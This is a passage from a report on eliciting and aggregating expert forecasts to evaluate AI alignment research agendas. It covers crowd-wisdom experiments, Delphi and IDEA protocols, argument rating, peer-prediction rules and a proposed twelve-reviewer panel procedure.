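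The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's forecasts, and made forecasts on the 33 most promising. One of the best was whether the testing organisation METR, or a similar group, would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5.

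Another informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take such a change as a sign of important new information. The result also suggests that members of a camp may change their views together, which is another reason to count agreement by camp.

The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, so the project can't show how divided the whole field is. Its lack of convergence is not unusual, though. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger tournament that preceded it in 2022. Four months of discussion there also failed to move either side much, despite incentives to share their best arguments. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had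 taken part in adversarial collaborations said beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

*Has either side turned out to be right?*

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have known answers. AI had improved faster than either the specialists or the superforecasters expected. On four AI benchmarks, the specialists had given the actual results an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk. A funder can't yet use these records to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

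The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a newer survey, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The panel was different and the question was about much smaller harms, so these answers don't show that the earlier camps have converged.

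The experts' forecasts of a larger disaster depended heavily on the pace of AI progress. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid.

### Find the assumption behind a split

Forecasts made under a stated assumption can help a funder find out whether that assumption causes a disagreement. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Views also varied more within the five groups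 than between them, so a person's job is a poor guide to their views.

A funder could do the same for an agenda. Suppose one camp gives it a 58% chance of passing its test and another gives it 22%. The funder suspects the camps disagree about whether good behaviour learned in training will carry over to new situations. The funder asks each camp how likely the behaviour is to carry over, and how likely the agenda is to pass if it does and if it doesn't.

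| | Camp | Assumption holds | Agenda passes if it holds | Agenda passes if not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | Supporters | 80% | 70% | 10% | 58% |
| | Opponents | 20% | 70% | 10% | 22% |
| Second possibility | Supporters | 50% | 90% | 26% | 58% |
| | Opponents | 50% | 40% | 4% | 22% |

In the first possibility, the whole disagreement is about the assumption. An experiment that settled it would bring both camps to 70% or both to 10%, so the funder should pay for the experiment. In the second, the same experiment would leave the camps 50 points apart if the assumption held and 22 if it did not. The average gap would be 36 points, the same as before the experiment, so the funder should look for another crux.

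The two groups in the adversarial collaboration differed in what would change their minds, and this difference may carry over to alignment agendas. The concerned group's best cruxes tended to be about alignment and alignment research, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. If debate passed a demanding test, the concerned group might become much less worried about AI, while the sceptics' forecasts might hardly move. A funder with both kinds of reviewer on a panel should expect them to disagree about how much a success matters even after they agree that it has happened. The size of the gap between the groups probably doesn't carry over, because they were forecasting events up to 2100, while an agenda's stated test might produce a result within a year or two.

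## Choose how to collect the judgements

A funder should ask reviewers for a probability and written reasons before they hear from one another, let them argue in small separate groups, and then ask each of them privately for a new probability. The order matters because hearing from one another makes people's answers more alike, whether or not it makes them more accurate. Experiments support most of this procedure, but nearly all of them used questions about trivia or company earnings, not research agendas.

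### A test for comparing designs

An *elicitation* is a planned procedure for collecting experts' judgements. A good one reduces noise or shared bias, and a bad one only makes the answers look alike. Experimenters can tell the difference by asking questions with known answers and using an identity called the *diversity prediction theorem*:

average individual error = error of the group's average + spread of the answers

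Error here means the squared distance between a prediction and the truth, and spread means the variance of the predictions. Suppose an agenda will score 50 on a test, and two reviewers predict 40 and 70. They talk, and both settle on 55.

| | Before talking | After talking |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual error | 250 | 25 |
| Error of the panel's average | 25 | 25 |
| Spread | 225 | 0 |

Both reviewers have improved, so a funder who consulted only one of them would be better off. A funder who averages their answers still gets 55, but has lost the warning of a 30-point gap, which meant that at least one reviewer was off by 15 points or more.

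If a design moves the average of a large group closer to the truth, it has probably reduced shared bias, since averaging many judgements already cancels most of the noise. In a small panel, the improvement could also come from less noise, for example because reviewers corrected one another's misreadings. A narrower spread of judgements doesn't help the funder unless the average also moves closer to the truth.

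### When people see one another's answers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. In groups of twelve, 144 students in Zurich sat in separate cubicles and estimated six quantities, such as the length of the Swiss–Italian border. They answered each question five times and earned money for every answer within 40% of the truth. Between rounds they saw either nothing, the group's average, or everyone's individual answers.

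When students in a study by Lorenz and colleagues saw other people's answers, the spread of answers shrank sharply and the students became more confident, but the group's error barely changed. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. The study scored how central the truth was from 0 to 6, where 6 means that half the answers lie on each side of it, and seeing others' answers lowered the score by about one point.

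Even the slight fall in the group's error was partly an accident. Most students guessed too low, while a few guessed absurdly high. For example, Switzerland registered 9,272 assaults in 2006, and the students' first answers had a median of 4,000 but an arithmetic mean of 135,051. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, 6,039, which averages logarithms and so reduces the effect of huge guesses. But the students who were shown an average saw the arithmetic mean, which led them to raise their low guesses.

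Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, replied that the students' own estimates had improved. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, answered that this follows from the theorem, because individual error has to fall if the group's error stays the same and the spread falls. They were more worried that an outsider consulting such a group might see a narrow range of confident answers and conclude that the truth must lie inside it.

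Both sides were right, but a funder is in the outsider's position. Discussion helps someone who must act on their own estimate, because they hear eleven others. A funder already has all twelve estimates, so discussion helps them only if it adds something new.

Later experiments confirm that individuals usually benefit. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, reanalysed six datasets, including Lorenz's, covering 2,236 cases of one group answering one question. The spread of answers shrank in 90% of cases. People who revised their answers after discussion, or after exchanging numbers on equal terms, were more likely to improve than to get worse, even when their group's average got worse. The most accurate people also tended to benefit. Reviewers may therefore be right that a meeting taught them a lot, even if it made their combined verdict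 less accurate.

### Hide earlier answers

One early mistake can spread through a panel whose members report numbers, as in an information cascade. Suppose the first of four reviewers overestimates an agenda's score by 10 points, and the other three would each have got it exactly right. If they all answer privately, the panel's average is 2.5 points too high. If the other three answer in turn and each moves halfway toward the average of the earlier answers, their scores are 5, 3.8 and 3.1 points too high, and the panel's average is 5.5 points too high.

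Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether hiding earlier answers helps, using Estimize, a website where financial analysts, students and others forecast companies' earnings. In 2015 the site hid other users' forecasts from randomly selected people for randomly selected stocks. Da and Huang matched each of these "blind" forecasts with one made at about the same time by a different user who could see the other forecasts.

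Individually, the blind forecasts were less accurate than the others, but their average beat the average of the others for 62 of 103 earnings announcements. Da and Huang calculate that if the two methods were equally good, the probability of such a result would be less than one in 10,000. A simple count of wins gives about 2%, which is still good evidence but much weaker.

In a pilot with 13 stocks, users made forecasts without seeing anyone else's, then could revise them after seeing everyone's. The average of the first forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Some margins were tiny. For Apple, the two averages missed by 7.44 and 7.45 cents a share.

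Estimize began hiding forecasts from all its users in November 2015. Its average forecast was more accurate than Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiment, and 64% of the time for the same stocks in the year after the switch. Other changes during that time could explain part of the gain, but Da and Huang found that growth in the number of users did not.

The users who couldn't see one another's forecasts could still see Wall Street's average forecast, so the site had removed only one shared influence. Similarly, collecting first answers privately stops alignment reviewers from copying one another but doesn't remove any bias they already had.

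### Why the experiments disagree

In some experiments, exchanging answers has made the group's average more accurate. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes one that Becker first published in 2017 with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities in pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar. Some worked in networks of 40 where everyone had the same number of contacts, and others in networks of 40 where one central person had far more contacts than anyone else. A control group revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

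In the 13 equal networks, people answered, saw the average of their contacts' answers, and revised twice.

| Change after two revisions | Equal networks |
|---|---|
| Spread (standard deviation) | Down 43% |
| Average individual error | Down 23% |
| Error of the group's median | Down 12% |
| Error of the group's mean | Down 10% |

The mean improved because people with larger errors tended to change their answers more, with a correlation of 0.41. Those who were nearly right changed their answers little, and the others moved toward them. Becker argues that Lorenz's experiment was too small to detect such an improvement.

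In the networks with a central person, the group improved if that person's first answer pulled the others toward the truth and got worse if it pulled them away.

Pilgrim and Becker explain both results with one formula. The change in the group's average equals the spread of the first answers, multiplied by how unequal people's influence is, multiplied by the correlation between influence and answers. If everyone has equal influence, the average doesn't move. If eleven reviewers give an agenda a 50% chance and a famous one gives it 80%, the simple average is 52.5%. But if the famous reviewer has a third of the total influence, the panel will settle on 60%, whether or not famous reviewers are more accurate.

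Exchanging numerical judgements helps only if reviewers know roughly how reliable their own are. People guessing the number of sweets in a jar seem to know this to some extent. There is less reason to expect this of people who judge research, because Gong and colleagues found that journal editors' confidence did not predict their accuracy. Alignment reviewers who don't change their judgements after seeing other people's may be stubborn rather than more accurate.

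*Wild guesses*

The best way to collect judgements also depends on the kind of question. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups did better if some people had more influence than others when a few first answers were far higher than the rest, but equal influence worked better when the first answers were evenly spread.

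Giving one randomly chosen person extra influence can make an average more accurate. Suppose the truth is 100, eleven people say 100, and one says 10,000. The simple average is 925. If you give a randomly chosen person a third of the influence and divide the rest equally among the others, you will probably pick one of the eleven, and the result will be 700, which is still bad but closer to the truth. The median would be 100, so a funder can limit the effect of outliers without giving anyone extra influence.

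Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so one very high estimate has a limited effect on the average. If eleven reviewers say 30% and one says 100%, the average is about 36%. A funder who asks for the probability that an agenda will pass its test should therefore average the answers with equal weight, and use the median for open-ended quantities such as costs or years.

*Numbers and arguments*

People can reach an answer that nobody started with if they exchange arguments, but if they exchange only numbers they can do little more than re-weight the answers they already have. Suppose three people guess that the Eiffel Tower is 100, 150 and 200 metres tall. No average of these guesses can exceed 200. But if one of them suggests comparing the tower with a hundred-storey building, at three metres a storey, they may all move to 300, which is much closer to the true height.

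Discussion also gives talkative or persuasive people more influence, even if everyone has the same right to speak. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvat (2020) use this uneven influence in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* to explain why open discussion sometimes works better than exchanging numerical estimates and sometimes works worse.

### Discussion in separate small groups

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that combined independent answers with group discussion. The researchers asked an audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone. Then 280 groups of five discussed some of the questions, spending about a minute on each, and agreed on answers.

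Averaging everyone's first answers gave an error 52% lower than a typical individual's. The average of the groups' agreed answers was about 49% more accurate than that, although it drew on only 1,400 people. Averages of just a few groups' answers were also more accurate than the average of the whole crowd.

Arguments seem to have been part of the reason. According to Delaware Public Media, groups most often reported that they had "shared arguments and reasoned together", and less often that they had followed the most confident or most stubborn member. These are self-reports, and people may prefer to think that they reasoned.

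Keeping the groups apart limits the damage when discussion goes wrong. If a persuasive speaker misleads one group, the others don't hear the argument, and averaging across the groups dilutes the error. In a single meeting of all twelve reviewers, the same speaker could mislead everyone.

The result may not fully apply to research. People can easily recognise a good way to estimate a tower's height when someone proposes it, but it is harder to recognise a good argument about how a future AI system will behave. The groups in the auditorium also had little reason to share a mistaken theory of towers, whereas separate groups of alignment researchers could all accept the same well-known objection. Small groups are therefore better at reducing noise, and at containing a bias that starts in one discussion, than at removing a bias the whole field shares.

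In the *TASTE* study, the closest test on alignment research, discussion raised agreement only among the most confident ratings, which may not have been the most accurate.

### Delphi and IDEA

The *Delphi method*, which dates from the 1950s, lets experts influence one another without meeting. As Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015) describe it in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, experts fill in private questionnaires, an organiser sends them a summary of the answers, the experts revise their answers, and the organiser takes the mean or median. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which feedback improved accuracy, whether it was statistics or arguments, and say they were surprised when Lorenz and colleagues found no such gain.

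Anonymous questionnaires keep influence fairly equal by stopping a senior researcher from dominating. But a round that sends back only an average may do little except shrink the spread of estimates. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information* reports that people follow a group's average substantially more than a list of individual estimates. In Lorenz's experiment, the true value moved further toward the edge of the range of estimates when students saw only the average. A Delphi organiser would do better to circulate every anonymous estimate with its reasons.

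The *IDEA protocol* adds a conversation. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. *Investigate.* Each expert studies the question and privately records a first estimate.
2. *Discuss.* The experts see one another's estimates and reasons, clear up ambiguous wording and argue about the evidence. They do not have to agree.
3. *Estimate.* Each expert privately records a second estimate.
4. *Aggregate.* The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically.

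The private first estimate serves the same purpose as Estimize's blind forecasts. The discussion then lets people exchange arguments, and because the second estimate is also private, nobody has to defend a change of mind in public.

Researchers have used IDEA to forecast whether published social science findings would replicate, meaning that a repeat of the study would give the same result. This task is closer to reviewing an agenda than answering trivia is, because experts have to judge from a written account whether a method is sound. But an agenda's success, unlike a replication's, may depend on systems that nobody has built. Success at forecasting replications would therefore be better evidence about the noise in agenda reviews than about the bias that reviewers share about future AI.

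### Choose the reviewers and what they read

A funder who wants to reduce shared bias has to do it when choosing reviewers, before any reviews are written. With the correlations assumed for the twelve-reviewer case (0.6 within groups and 0.1 between them), four reviewers from each of three groups are equivalent to 3.3 independent experts. For the same number of paid reviews, three reviewers from each of four groups would be equivalent to 3.9, and two from each of six groups to 4.6.

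Reviewers can also examine different evidence. Suppose three experiments bear on an agenda, each points the right way 80% of the time, and their flaws are unrelated. As before, a reviewer reads an experiment correctly 75% of the time, and the funder starts at 30%. If all twelve reviewers recommend the agenda, the funder's conclusion depends on who read what:

| Reading assigned to the twelve reviewers | Agenda's probability after a 12–0 vote |
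|---|---|
| Everyone reads the same experiment | 63% |
| Everyone reads all three, and votes with the majority of them | 79% |
| Each group of four reads a different experiment | 96% |

The middle figure generously assumes that nobody misreads anything. It is still lower than the last one because, when everyone reads all three experiments, their votes don't show whether the experiments agreed. When each group reads a different experiment, three unanimous groups suggest that all three experiments were favourable.

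The funder would have trouble meeting the assumptions behind these calculations, because specialists have already read the best-known results and can't forget them. The funder could instead give each group a different body of evidence to check closely, such as the raw data from one experiment or an unpublished attempt to repeat another. Someone would then have to bring the evidence together, because a reviewer who sees only part of it may miss a problem that appears only when two results are compared.

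### What written reasons add

Reasons are most useful when experts share some evidence but each also has some of their own. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a mathematical model, not an experiment. In the model, experts report in turn, and each expert's opinion is a sum of pieces of evidence, some of which other experts may also have. If experts give only numbers, later experts see totals and can't tell which evidence those totals already include. Giving reasons as well lets later experts add only what is new.

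The numbers are enough when the experts' evidence doesn't overlap, because nothing could be counted twice, or when the overlap is known to be complete, because the second expert has nothing to add. When the overlap is partial, Srinivasan and colleagues find that reasons let the group learn faster and raise the limit on how much it can learn.

Suppose, for example, that twelve reviewers each have the same amount of normally distributed evidence, and that a fraction ρ of it is common to all twelve, so their errors have correlation ρ. If the reviewers give no reasons, the effective number of experts is 12/(1 + 11ρ), as before. If they give complete reasons, the funder can count the shared evidence once and add each reviewer's own evidence, which makes the effective number ρ + 12(1 − ρ).

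| Shared part of the evidence (ρ) | Worth with numbers only | Worth with complete reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the twelve-reviewer case, the correlations would be 0.6 within groups and 0.1 between them if all twelve reviewers shared 10% of their evidence, each group shared another 50%, and each reviewer alone held the remaining 40%. If the reviewers gave their complete reasons, the panel would be worth 0.1 + 3 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.4 = 6.4 independent experts, almost twice the earlier 3.3. The reasons would determine whether the agenda's probability rose or fell from 55%.

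In practice, the reasons reviewers give are never complete. An experienced reviewer may have a bad feeling about an agenda and be unable to say why. The calculation also treats everything the reviewers share as genuine evidence. If they share a mistaken assumption, writing it down doesn't correct it, but it lets an outsider notice it.

Writing reasons takes effort, so Srinivasan and colleagues also propose paying experts for it. A supervisor keeps a running forecast, and each expert earns money according to how much their report improves it. The supervisor announces beforehand that they will ignore reports without reasons. No expert can then expect to gain by lying or leaving out the reasons, as long as the others are honest. The payments require an outcome to score the forecast against, so they suit a test that will finish in a year or two. A funder can adopt one part of the scheme immediately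 by sending back any review that gives a number without an explanation.

### Rate arguments as well as conclusions

Once reviewers have written down their reasons, other reviewers can judge those reasons. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, argue for doing this on questions that have no accessible right answer and no accepted method for finding one. They say that people on both sides of a debate can often agree on how good an argument is, especially if they see it next to the position it attacks.

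Their example is utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most well-being. Philosophers have not settled whether it is true, but they can agree that it has trouble with infinite amounts of well-being, and that this objection is hard to answer but less central than the objection that consequences are not all that matters. They can also agree that the objection about infinite well-being hardly applies if the utilitarian was discussing only finite cases.

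The dataset contains 951 critiques of positions on subjects including AI safety, decision theory and ethics. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales. *Centrality* is how important the disputed point is to the position, and *strength* is how successfully the critique attacks that point. Raters also scored correctness, clarity, irrelevant material and the critique overall. Except in some early ratings, the rating form did not show who or what had written a critique, but raters could often recognise an AI model's writing.

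When two raters differed widely, they discussed the critique. A rater who had overlooked something could add a new score with an explanation, but the original score always stayed in the dataset. Keeping both scores lets anyone check whether the discussion raised a new point or only moved the raters' scores closer together.

One critique argues that approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, still forces voters to think strategically. Four raters gave the critique strength scores from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. They largely agreed on how damaging the critique was, but disagreed about whether to record its limits under strength or centrality. Cooper and colleagues recommend multiplying the strength and centrality scores instead of using either alone.

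This example may show more agreement than usual, and the dataset is a poor measure of how much experts in general would agree. One person, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and at least 444 critiques have only one rating. The six raters could also share a view of what makes an argument good. The claim that judging arguments leads to better conclusions is still an assumption.

For an alignment agenda, rating arguments could still show the funder where a disagreement lies. Two reviewers of the debate agenda might disagree about whether it will work but agree that the central objection is that nobody can guarantee a system in training will try its best arguments. They might also agree that an objection about tired human judges is correct but minor. If they give the central objection very different strength scores, the funder knows what to ask them about next.

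### A protocol for reviewing an agenda

The following procedure is for a panel of twelve, with three reviewers from each of four groups. At least one group should have nothing to gain from the agenda's success and no work that depends on its main assumption.

1. *Fix the question.* State the test, the deadline and what counts as passing. Ask separately how much a pass would be worth.
2. *Record links.* Ask about training, employers, funders, co-authors and reading before the reviewers meet.
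3. *Divide the evidence.* Give everyone the same short description of the agenda, and give each group a different result to check in detail.
4. *Collect private first answers.* Each reviewer gives a starting probability, a final probability, the findings that moved them, and the assumption that would change their mind if it were false. The form can also include seed questions and a prediction of what the other reviewers will say.
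5. *Circulate the reasons without names or probabilities.* Each reviewer rates the main arguments for centrality and strength.
6. *Discuss at separate tables.* Use three tables of four, with one member from each group at every table. A neutral chair asks the least senior person to speak first.
7. *Collect private second answers.* Reviewers who change their probability say which fact or argument changed it.
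8. *Combine the answers.* Give each group equal weight, correct for the correlations, and report the first and second answers side by side.

Mixing the groups at each table gives the discussion more independent views to draw on. With the same correlations, a table with one member from each of four groups is equivalent to 3.1 independent experts, while three members of one group are equivalent to only 1.4.

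The funder still has to choose between each reviewer's first and second answers. If a reviewer changed their mind because of a fact they had missed or an argument they can explain, the second answer is probably better. If they changed it only because most of the others disagreed, the funder should keep the first, because the others' opinions are already counted in the total. First answers are also the safest ones to use for estimating the panel's error correlation, since discussion makes later answers more alike.

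| Step | Best evidence for it | Tested on alignment research? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit across groups | Calculation from correlations | No |
| Divide the evidence | Calculation only | No |
| Private first answers | Earnings forecasts | No |
| Equal influence | Picture-based estimates | No |
| Written reasons | Mathematical model | No |
| Rate arguments | Dataset that includes AI safety | Partly, for agreement but not accuracy |
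| Discuss in small groups | General-knowledge questions | Partly, for agreement but not accuracy |

No one has tested the whole procedure on alignment agendas. A funder with a hundred applications could not afford it for each one, but could use just the first four steps for most of them. These steps cost little more than an ordinary review, and they record what each reviewer thought before hearing from the others, which is the hardest information to recover later.

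*Signs of failure*

| What the funder sees | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| First answers share unusual phrases or the same factual mistake | Reviewers talked beforehand, or relied on one summary |
| The spread falls, but nobody names a new fact or argument | Reviewers conformed |
| Confidence rises more than the evidence does | Reviewers took agreement for proof |
| Every table moves toward one person's first answer | That person had influence outside their own table |
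| The best-known reviewers change least, whatever their arguments | Status decided the result |
| All the reasons lead back to one paper | The panel holds little more evidence than that paper |

Suppose the original twelve reviewers vote 9–3 in private, hold one long meeting and then vote 12–0. With the same correction for correlation, the 12–0 vote would raise the agenda's probability from 30% to 77%, compared with 55% for the private vote. Before accepting the higher figure, the funder should read the three dissenters' written reasons for changing their votes. If one found a mistake in their own reasoning, the probability should rise somewhat. If all three wrote that they did not want to hold up the decision, it should stay at 55%.

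## Ask experts to predict each other's answers

If reviewers give their own answers and also predict what the other reviewers will answer, a funder can estimate how much of their agreement comes from evidence they all share. Such predictions, called *peer predictions*, have improved group judgements about capital cities, art prices and calorie counts. They have helped much less with forecasts of real events, and none of these tests involved research agendas.

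### The surprisingly popular rule

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that turns out to be more popular than people predicted. A funder would apply this rule in four steps:

1. Ask each reviewer privately whether the agenda is promising, meaning that they expect it to pass its test.
2. Ask each reviewer what percentage of the panel will say yes.
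3. Average these predictions.
4. Choose "promising" if the actual percentage is higher than the average prediction, and "not promising" if it is lower.

Suppose 70% of a large panel call an agenda promising, but the panel predicted that 80% would. "Not promising" got 30% of the votes when the panel expected 20%, so the rule picks that answer even though most of the panel voted against it.

To see why this can make sense, suppose 90% of reviewers call an agenda promising if it is good, and 70% do if it is bad. The reviewers know these percentages and start with even odds that the agenda is good. Each then studies it and reaches a view.

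| Reviewer's own answer | Chance they give that the agenda is good | Percentage they expect to say "promising" |
|---|---|---|
| Promising | 56% | 81% |
| Not promising | 25% | 75% |

Both predictions fall between 70% and 90%, because every reviewer thinks the agenda could be either good or bad. The actual figure will be 70% if the agenda is bad, which is below both predictions, and 90% if it is good, which is above both. The majority says "promising" in either case, so the funder can't tell from the majority verdict alone whether the agenda is good.

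These are the voting rates of the like-minded group whose dissents counted for more than its endorsements. The funder in that example needed the group's past record to learn the rates, but peer predictions can reveal something similar when there is no record. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) uses them to estimate how common each answer would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The model gives a probability that the claim is true, while the simple rule only picks an answer.

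Voting can count shared evidence too often. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals and students whether twentieth-century artworks cost more than $30,000. Most art costs less, and people relied on that fact when they did not recognise a piece, so the vote counted the same fact once for each of them. For a $100,000 artwork, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, but the majority of professionals was right only 10% of the time. Choosing the answer that was more popular than people predicted in effect lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%. A panel whose members all know that most agendas fail could reject a good one for the same reason that the majority misjudged expensive art.

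### Why confidence is not enough

It might seem simpler to ask reviewers how sure they are and give the confident ones more weight. Prelec and colleagues show that this can fail even if everyone reasons perfectly. They describe two questions on which the votes and confidence levels are identical but the right answers are opposite:

| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
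| Average confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

The two questions differ only in the predictions. On the first, at least 67% were likely to vote yes whether or not yes was correct, so 67% is at the low end of what was expected and is poor support for yes. On the second, only 17% would have voted yes if the answer were no, so the same 67% supports yes.

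### What the rule assumes

The rule requires each answer to be more common when it is right than when it is wrong. It also assumes that reviewers start with the same probabilities and know roughly how the panel would vote if each answer were right. Real reviewers will have only a vague idea of this. Prelec and colleagues argue that the rule tolerates some of this ignorance, because people who find the prediction too hard tend to guess 50%, which moves the result toward the ordinary majority verdict.

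Even under ideal conditions, the rule finds only the answer best supported by the panel's evidence. If every reviewer wrongly assumes that good behaviour in training will carry over to more capable systems, and nobody has a reason to doubt it, their predictions won't expose the mistake. The rule is therefore better at correcting for shared evidence than for shared bias. It can help with a bias if a minority of reviewers know about it and realise that most of their colleagues don't.

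Reviewers can also manipulate the rule. Someone who wants an agenda funded could predict very little support for it, so that the actual support looks surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the *Bayesian truth serum*, a scoring system that rewards people for predicting accurately and for giving answers that prove more common than predicted.

### How well it has worked

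Prelec and colleagues tested the rule in seven studies, each with between 20 and 51 people. Across 490 items, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. These items covered about 300 different questions, because three groups answered the same 50 questions about state capitals and two groups priced the same 90 artworks.

The rule did best on the state capital questions, where it cut errors by 48%, compared with 14% on general-knowledge questions. Each capital question asked whether a state's largest city was its capital. People who knew only that the city was large had a misleading clue, and those who knew the real capital could guess that others would be fooled. Research agendas may not divide people so clearly into those who know a decisive fact and those who don't.

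Forecasting is more like reviewing agendas, since nobody can look up the answer. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, asked people to predict American football games, the 2018 US elections and basketball games. The table shows the number of correct predictions, with half a point for a tie.

| Events | Forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular rule |
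|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All the students | 116.5 | 111 |
| | Students with the best quiz scores | 127.5 | 130 |
| 110 election races | Everyone | 87 | 88 |
| | People who called themselves extremely knowledgeable | 85 | 79 |
| | People with the best quiz scores | 87.5 | 91 |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly basketball and betting enthusiasts | 306.5 | 313 |

The rule did better when the forecasters had shown that they knew the subject, but by margins small enough to be luck. It did worse with the full group of students and with people who only claimed to be experts. Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat the rule on all three sets of events. Rutchick and colleagues summarise an earlier study of football games by Lee and colleagues, in which the rule did worse than a majority vote even among self-described experts.

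These results suggest that a funder should test reviewers' knowledge before relying on their peer predictions. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the majority of five experts predicted AI research results no better than chance. If none of the experts knew anything beyond the common view, the rule could not have uncovered any hidden knowledge.

The rule can also fail systematically. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) applies it to language models, using predictions calculated from how the models' answers relate to one another. Under the paper's assumptions, the rule is less accurate on average than a majority vote.

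### What twelve predictions could reveal

In the twelve-reviewer case, peer predictions could help the funder work out what kind of reviewers are on the panel. Suppose the reviewers start with even odds that the agenda is good, and know how often reviewers like them recommend good and bad agendas. They vote 9–3 (75%) in favour.

| | Ordinary reviewers | Generous reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a good agenda | 65% | 90% |
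| Recommend a bad agenda | 35% | 70% |
| Average prediction of support | 52% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio of the 9–3 vote, if independent | 41 | 0.36 |
| Agenda's probability, starting from the funder's 30% | 95% | 13% |

If the average prediction is close to 52%, the vote is evidence for the agenda, though the funder still has to correct for correlated errors. If it is close to 80%, the same vote is evidence against the agenda, because a good agenda would probably have won more support.

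But twelve reviewers are too few for the rule to be reliable. If one more of the generous reviewers had voted in favour, support would have been 83%, and the rule would have given the opposite verdict. If half of all agendas are good, the rule would be right about 82% of the time with twelve generous reviewers who judge separately, and about 99% of the time with a hundred. A majority vote of the twelve would be right only a little more than half the time. A funder with a small panel should treat surprisingly low support as a reason to reread the dissenters' arguments, but shouldn't reject the agenda on that basis alone.

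Reviewers' own opinions also affect their predictions. McCoy and Prelec cite a study in which students said whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Those who would wear it predicted that 61% of other students would too, and those who refused predicted 30%. Predicting this way can be reasonable, since your own answer is some evidence about other people's. But a reviewer who mostly talks to members of one camp may overestimate how many people on a mixed panel share their view, so the funder should tell reviewers which groups are on the panel before asking for predictions.

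### Pivoting for numerical estimates

For scores and other numbers, the funder can use *pivoting*, which Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, designed to separate shared evidence from private evidence. Each reviewer gives an estimate and predicts the average of everyone else's. The simplest version, the *minimal pivot*, moves the panel's average away from the average prediction:

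adjusted estimate = mean estimate + (mean estimate − mean prediction).

If reviewers rate an agenda 60 on average and predict an average of 65, the adjusted rating is 60 + (60 − 65), or 55.

The method works because reviewers' predictions tend to be closer than their ratings to what the shared evidence suggests. Suppose the evidence everyone has seen suggests a rating of 70, while the evidence that reviewers hold individually suggests 50 on average. Each reviewer gives the two equal weight, so the mean rating is 60. To predict the others' ratings, each reviewer has to guess what the others' individual evidence suggests. The best guess is the reviewer's own rating, so each prediction is halfway between 70 and that rating, and the mean prediction is 65.

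In a very large panel, errors in the individual evidence cancel out, and the best estimate is 50. With twelve reviewers, it is about 51.5, because the shared evidence should still count once. The minimal pivot gives 55, which adjusts in the right direction but by too little.

How early depends on how much weight reviewers give to their own evidence, which the funder can't see. All three rows below would produce a mean rating of 60 and a mean prediction of 65:

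| Weight on own evidence | Shared evidence suggests | Best estimate for a very large panel |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85 | 54 |
| 50% | 70 | 50 |
| 25% | 67 | 40 |

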